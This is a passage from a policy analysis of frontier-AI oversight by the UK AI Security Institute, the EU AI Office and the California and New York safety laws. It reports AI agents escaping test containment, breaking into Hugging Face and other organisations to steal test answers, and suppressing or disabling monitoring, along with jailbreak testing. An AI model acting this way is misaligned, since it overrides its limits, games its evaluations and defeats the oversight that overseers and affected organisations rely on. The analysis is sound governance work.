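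The committee praises AISI's work and credits it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. But it concludes that cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The table compares five of them with what AISI can do now.

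| What a public body needs | What AISI has now | Gap the committee identified |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model before release | The developer's agreement | No statutory power to get access |
| A check on a developer's safety claims | Its own tests of the model it receives | No independent verification of the claims |
| Control over use inside the company | Whatever the developer chooses to share or change | Too few controls on internal use, training and containment |
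| News of incidents | Voluntary reports | No mandatory reporting |
| A way to stop a dangerous release | Persuasion | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

The other gaps concern undefined thresholds for acceptable risk, the lack of a duty to show evidence of safety before release, irreversible releases such as open weights, liability, and whistleblowers.

A law could force a developer to hand over a model and still leave AISI unable to confirm much of what the developer says about it. Tests can show that a filter fails, but they are much less useful for checking a claim that only a few employees can use the version without filters, or that the company has reported every serious incident. To check claims like these, someone would need to see records and question staff.

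Fable 5 shows the third problem. Anthropic released the model after AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. AISI may well have been content with the release, since nothing public suggests it asked Anthropic to wait. But if it had asked and Anthropic had refused, AISI would have had no further recourse under British law.

Rost, who includes AISI among six case studies of AI oversight, holds that accountability requires outsiders to be able to observe what an organisation does, and a competent body to be able to make it justify itself and impose consequences. AISI does much to help outsiders observe what developers do. It has the expertise to assess a developer's justification, but it cannot demand one or impose consequences.

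### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Parliament could give these powers to AISI or to another body. The business committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, and it suggests legislation that would include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants to protect AISI's cooperation with developers, which is easier if a separate body enforces the rules. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

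Britain already separates regulation from investigation in aviation. One body licenses airlines, and another investigates crashes without assigning blame, so that pilots and engineers will talk to it freely. AISI depends on similar frankness. Everyone benefits when a developer's engineer tells a tester about a half-fixed weakness, but the engineer is less likely to do so if the tester can fine the company.

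Keeping testing separate from regulation would also make the test results more trustworthy, because an agency that had just approved a model would have a reason to play down a bad result from its own laboratory. And after the July incident, it would be odd for AISI to enforce containment rules unless another body held it to the same rules.

A regulator without its own testers would have to rely on AISI for almost every technical judgment. If AISI passed on everything it learned, developers would soon treat the two as one body, which would defeat the purpose of keeping them separate. But the regulator couldn't do its job if AISI shared nothing, so any law would need to specify which findings AISI must hand over, perhaps only those above a set level of danger. Companies would need to know this before testing started.

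A broader argument against legal powers is that AISI could lose the cooperation and the people that make it effective. A law can require a developer to provide a model by a certain date, but it can't easily make the developer's staff helpful. A company that now gives AISI a version without safeguards, with engineers on hand to answer questions, might instead provide only what the law requires and communicate through its lawyers. Some people who joined AISI to do research might also leave if the job became collecting evidence for court cases.

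Britain also has limited leverage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Britain could stop a company from selling a model to British customers, but the company could keep training it and selling it elsewhere.

This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it, because Britain hasn't tried. Recent American experience suggests the opposite. After the Commerce Department forced two models offline in June, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access and computing power, and OpenAI agreed to delay a launch when officials merely asked. Washington has far more power over American companies than London does, so this experience applies only partly to Britain.

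A narrow power would probably do little harm. It could let a separate regulator demand pre-release access and reports of serious incidents, but only from developers that had refused to provide them voluntarily. Companies that already work well with AISI would notice hardly any change. A power to stop a release is harder to get right because the regulator would need a threshold for what counts as too dangerous, and the committee lists the lack of such thresholds as a separate gap.

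### The directors' letter and the government's answer

For a long time ministers saw no need for AISI to become a regulator. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding functions. The government replied that AISI was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

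The summer's incidents made that position harder to defend. On September 4, 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a statement three days later, Narayan announced or restated many spending and guidance measures, including £115 million for two programs, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government team that responds to incidents involving AI agents, but gave AISI no new powers. On September 23 Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit it to any of them.

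AISI's directors then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". The government published the letter the next day, which is unusual, as is for civil servants to write to a prime minister in such terms. The hedging makes the letter more credible, because AISI has seen more unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies.

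Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, sets out four principles he wants other countries to discuss. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. AI should be developed for good, with the most capable models kept away from people who would misuse them.

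The principles address several of the gaps the committee identified, particularly on incidents and verification, but are vaguer about who could stop a release. Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He told MPs they came partly from talks with the leading developers, some of whom had said governments needed to step in.

An international agreement would deal with jurisdiction better than a British law, since the United States can compel companies that Britain can't. But it would probably take longer, and it may never come. Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies would give AISI a much better view of internal use, but each developer can refuse to let them in until Parliament or another government makes it compulsory.

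## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a small safety staff

The European Union already has most of the legal powers British MPs want. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024, and developers of general-purpose AI models have had obligations under it since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those obligations through its AI Office. It can now demand documents, test a model, tell a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover. By early December it had sent two rounds of questions and was still assessing some of the answers.

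### What developers owe the EU

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These harms include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

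Developers must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, according to the Commission's guidance. This helps with the step Kwon and Casper consider the most fragile, because officials can learn that a model exists before it launches. They still depend on the company to report the model, but a company that doesn't is breaking a rule.

Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet these duties. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, according to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send more requests to developers that have not signed.

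Models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. This makes little difference at the frontier, because models that old are no longer among the best.

### From a conversation to a withdrawal

The AI Office calls informal technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice". In these, its staff discuss a developer's risk assessments with the company. The office held them for a year before it could enforce anything, and they continue. If a dialogue doesn't settle a concern, the office can use four formal powers.

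If the office were worried about Tarnwick, the hypothetical company whose model can take over hospital networks, it could use Article 91 to demand the company's technical documentation, test reports and other compliance material.

If a developer's answers to the office are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself. It can also do so after its scientific panel formally alerts it to a systemic risk. The office can request access through an API (a connection that lets testers' software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

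If the evaluation shows that Tarnwick's filters don't work, Article 93 allows the office to request measures ranging from fixing the filters to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Tarnwick could instead offer commitments to deal with the risk. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of $50 billion in the previous year up to $1.5 billion, which is more than a leading system costs to develop from scratch. But using the previous year's turnover favors companies that grow quickly. If a developer tripled its turnover to $50 billion this year, the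 Commission could fine it at most $500 million now, because its turnover last year was about $16.7 billion.

Article 101 appears to apply the same 3% ceiling on fines to a developer that ignores a request or blocks an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that figure seems to come from the Act's rules on misleading national authorities. A lawyer told The Next Web that either failure is "finable on its own". The power to fine these failures may be the most useful one for a small office, because showing that a company withheld a document is much easier than showing that its model is dangerous.

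Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. This conflicts with Article 93, which mentions restriction, withdrawal and recall. His claim is more accurate when a company refuses to comply, because the penalty is then a fine. He also doubts that a restriction would achieve much if people could still reach the model online.

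None of these powers requires a developer to get the office's approval before releasing a model. An evaluation normally comes after a request for documents, so the office may well be testing a model that Europeans are already using.

### About forty people for the hardest questions

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The counts may differ because they were taken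 on different dates or used different definitions of staff.

A broader count includes both the regulation and compliance unit and the unit responsible for the risks of the most advanced models. Together they employed 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expected about 40 more positions to become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission has advertised for contract staff but must still fill the posts, and developers can easily offer higher pay.

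Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Steady growth from 71 people in 2026 to 160 in 2030 would mean about 93 in 2027. The office is ahead of that pace if all 111 people in the two units count, but if only the safety unit counts, it has about a quarter of the recommended 160. Enforcement also needs lawyers and compliance officers, but they can't find out whether a developer's test missed a dangerous ability.

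The office's work is growing too. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, has made the office responsible for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI within very large online platforms. On May 18, five members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss and the Parliament's lead on AI, Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks.

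The office can get help from outside. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, is the office's chief scientific adviser. It also works with external evaluators and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The panel could add a lot of skill to a short, well-defined evaluation, but its members are advisers, not permanent staff who can follow a company from month to month.

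Outside evaluators also need access to the models. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June to share it. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Anthropic at one point declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. During the same period, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Since August the office has been able to require access under Article 92, but there is no public sign that it has used this power yet.

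### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then.

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests from the office. According to Virkkunen's interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, these companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules, not answer questions about dangerous models. They had failed to publish the summary of their training data or to answer informal questions about copyright.

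The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name them. She said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

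According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked how developers protect their models, physically and against hackers, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

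These questions are good, but the developer answers them itself, and a staff of about 40 has to notice what the answers leave out.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer to a simple request, but it can fine one for not answering only after issuing a binding decision that demands the information. Euractiv describes similar steps under the AI Act. Companies are legally required to supply what the Commission formally requests, but if one doesn't reply, the Commission sends a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

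A company could therefore gain some time by not answering the first letter. But this would attract attention from an office that can test its models, so most companies will probably reply. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

### What happened over the summer

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Days later, Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. More cases then became public.

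| Incident | When it became public | What the AI Office got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software, in May | September, through outside researchers | No formal report |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | A report from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | July 30 | Notice shortly before Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI agents used a German-language website as a makeshift forum | Around the start of September | No report |
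| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | September 18 | Not public |

Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei complained about the Hugging Face incident, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because the companies could have told the Commission without telling the Parliament, where Benifei sits.

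RubyGems is the more worrying case for a regulator. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files. It is unclear how many of those files came from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The public learned of the incident from outside researchers, four months after it happened and more than a month after the AI Office got its powers.

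Governments elsewhere had similar trouble. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

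### When is an incident serious enough to report?

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it is hard to decide which incidents are serious. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

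DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Fischer and Presta point out that the Hugging Face attack arguably did none of these. Under Commission guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but future incidents may fall outside the rule.

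The definition fits this kind of failure poorly because it depends on the harm that followed. If an agent escapes from a test and only reads public web pages, its developer may have nothing to report, even though the containment failed as badly as it would have in a destructive attack. A regulator trying to prevent the destructive attack would want to hear about both kinds of escape. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since the company reported what seems to have been its worst incident and not the others. In early September the Commission publicly urged developers to take reporting seriously.

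### Does the Act cover a test that went wrong?

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the July incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. It asked how the companies test and contain their models, and for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

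On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some earlier articles had said that the EU was already "investigating" the companies, which is fair as a loose description, but no formal investigation had begun by December 6.

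The companies have a serious legal defense. Apollo Research quotes Article 2(8), which exempts "research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service. The models escaped during tests, so lawyers can argue that the Act did not apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation" and says its rules depend on when a product reaches the market.

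One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these tests reached Hugging Face's real servers. However, "real-world conditions" suggests a trial that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory, and these tests were supposed to stay inside.

The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model "might constitute market placement", and that it will look at each incident separately. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. This reading would be easier to apply to a model that employees already use for their daily work than to one the company is still testing to decide whether to use it.

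One of the models may also have been on sale already. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, but The Next Web reports that one was Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9. If that is right and the test took place after the launch, the exemption for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply to Sol. The Commission could quickly establish this from OpenAI's records.

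The Commission's best argument may rest on the company's wider duties. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would have to show that the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk that its model would get out, but would not need to treat the test as a product launch.

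Even this argument is open to dispute, because the same exemption might cover the research in which the developer should have assessed the risk. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued against reading the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts acting in the real world. Uuk's reading fits the Act's purpose, but a court may give more weight to the wording of Article 2(8).

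### What only the companies can tell the office

The victims of an intrusion can tell the office what reached their servers. They don't have OpenAI's or Anthropic's records, so they can't say what instructions the agents had, what access company staff had given them, which alarms went off and who ignored them, or whether the same agents entered other systems that nobody has checked.

Testing the models under Article 92 would answer only part of this. It could show that a model can break out of a certain kind of sandbox, but not whether managers knew this in May or why the company's monitoring missed it.

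The office has some other sources of information. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and allowed METR to investigate it, and Anthropic published its own assessment of its incidents. These are helpful, but each company could have refused. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models. The discovery of the RubyGems incident shows that outside researchers can find traces of an agent on a public website, though this would be harder on a private network.

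Even with the full record, the office might struggle to choose a remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Withdrawing the old model from the market would then change very little. Pandit suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with its safety problems. This would address the cause, provided the office can apply the restriction to models still in testing and check that the company complies.

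### A fair comparison with the Digital Services Act?

Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and within four months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

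The AI Office has moved at a similar pace so far. It sent requests within about three weeks of getting its powers, and if it opens cases in December or January, it will have taken four to five months. That is not slow, and the lack of fines does not prove that the office is weak. Christoph had hoped it would begin with routine questions to developers instead of waiting for a disaster, and the August requests partly met that hope.

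The comparison is weaker in other respects. Christoph acknowledges that the DSA team was larger and had experience from years of competition cases. Its evidence was also easier to get. One accusation against X was that its interface was deceptive, which any official with an account could check, while officials in Brussels can't see an AI company's internal tests without its help.

American pressure may also slow the office down. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American too, so a large fine could start another trade dispute.

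The speed of AI development is a bigger problem for the comparison. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case, the platform was still much the same kind of product. On METR's trend, the time horizons of the best models would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The Commission could act sooner by accepting binding commitments under Article 93 or by fining a company that withholds information. But if it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and takes as long as it did with X, it would decide around the end of 2028, by which time the company will probably have retired every model involved.

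## California and New York: enforcing what developers write about themselves

California and New York have much weaker powers over frontier models than the EU. Their AI laws make large developers publish their own safety rules and report accidents, and the state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own rules or fails to report an accident. Neither law lets officials test a model, approve its release or order its withdrawal. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

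An earlier version of New York's act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It lowers the maximum to $1 million and otherwise follows California's law closely.

### What the statutes require

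*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not covered, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

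Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with billions in investment but little revenue would not qualify as large. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the attorney general's penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
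|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
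| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

New York's act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. It does not set the thresholds or specify how good a safeguard has to be. The report that comes with each new model must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

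### How much the developer decides

Suppose Tarnwick, the company whose model can take over hospital networks, writes in its framework that it will hold back any model with "severe" cyber risk. Tarnwick then chooses the tests, runs them, decides whether the risk is severe and publishes a summary. If it decides the risk is only moderate, an official would have trouble proving that it broke its own rule.

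Real frameworks often give developers this much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

Writing a precise rule can make a company easier to prosecute. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a case like this would be much easier for a prosecutor than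 one about the meaning of "severe". A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to leave numbers out of its framework.

The developer also makes the first decision about whether an event is reportable. Both laws count four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
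- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and no known estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so the attack would probably count only under the fourth heading. OpenAI could argue that its agents got past network controls without deceiving anyone, or that the attack did not reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October the company disclosed that it had found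 agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That finding fits the heading better, but someone still has to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and OpenAI is the first to make that judgment.

OpenAI has told California investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 may have required reports on few of these, or none. Reports to the state are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed any. The law's definition of a reportable incident has much the same weakness as the EU's, because it depends mostly on how much harm followed.

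New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't put off reporting until it finishes a long internal review. California's 15 days run from discovery. But a short deadline doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, so a victim could have filed its own report.

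### Some checks on the developer

Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These bans should deter a company from inventing a test result or denying one it has. They do much less to prevent weak testing, because a developer that gives a model poor tools and reports the low score has said nothing false.

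The laws also make it harder for developers to weaken their frameworks quietly. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had argued that without such explanations, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible update or a weakening. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

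The confidential quarterly summaries on internal use cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that a large developer has made. In New York, the developer can propose a schedule other than quarterly. Read literally, "any" may leave a company that has assessed nothing with nothing to send. But the company's framework must say how it assesses internal risks, and ignoring the framework would be a separate violation. The summaries at least alert an official that a powerful model may exist before customers see it.

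New York's office can pass these summaries and incident reports to other public bodies, including the attorney general. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states with little AI expertise and let officials compare what a company told each state.

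California's whistleblower section may be its most useful addition, since most of the evidence is inside the companies. It protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a violation of the law or a danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the section covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who came across a hidden test result might have to rely on California's general employment law.

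New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general law too. However, in September the state's attorney general, Letitia James, publicised an online portal for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model a tier from one to three, with particular safeguards for each tier.

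OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, noticed this and accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the accusation on September 14.

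All the evidence was public, so a small nonprofit could spot a possible violation by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards, without any access to its models. That is a strength of the law's publication rules. But the same method would not catch a company that published the wrong tier.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had openly rated Astra "critical" on cyber risk, the framework's highest level. However, the Midas Project says the framework has no category for loss of control. If so, OpenAI's defense is weakest on loss of control, which its agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

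There are two possible violations here, and they need different evidence. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it failed to follow its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the system cards, it may have failed to publish a complete summary of its assessments. To find out which, an investigator would need:

- any internal record of the tiers, with dates showing whether staff assigned them before each release;
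- the tests behind them, especially for loss of control;
- evidence that the safeguards for each tier were in place;
- messages or minutes explaining why the tiers were missing from the system cards.

The first and last of these are ordinary work for a state lawyer. The other two require someone who can judge whether a test was sound, and California has no equivalent of AISI to consult.

OpenAI could also dispute part of the accusation on legal grounds. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and a missing tier for harmful manipulation may have little to do with that. This argument would be hard to make about loss of control, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

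California Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced any action over the missing tiers. He may have asked OpenAI about them privately, as investigators often do before deciding whether to sue.

The Midas Project had made an earlier accusation in February about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog said the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards because OpenAI had rated the model's cyber ability "high". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. According to Gallagher, who wrote for the Midas Project, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both found the wording clear. A court could settle the disagreement, but probably long after customers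 had moved on to a newer model.

### A lawsuit under older laws

Bonta did act on the Hugging Face attack. He announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law. Bonta sued on November 16.

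The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in an insecure environment, ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told AP that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The company also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

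The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds a lot like the conduct SB 53 penalises.

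The older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 only lets the attorney general recover a penalty. Using the older laws also avoids the argument over whether the July attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident. California also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from the company's 2025 restructuring. That agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

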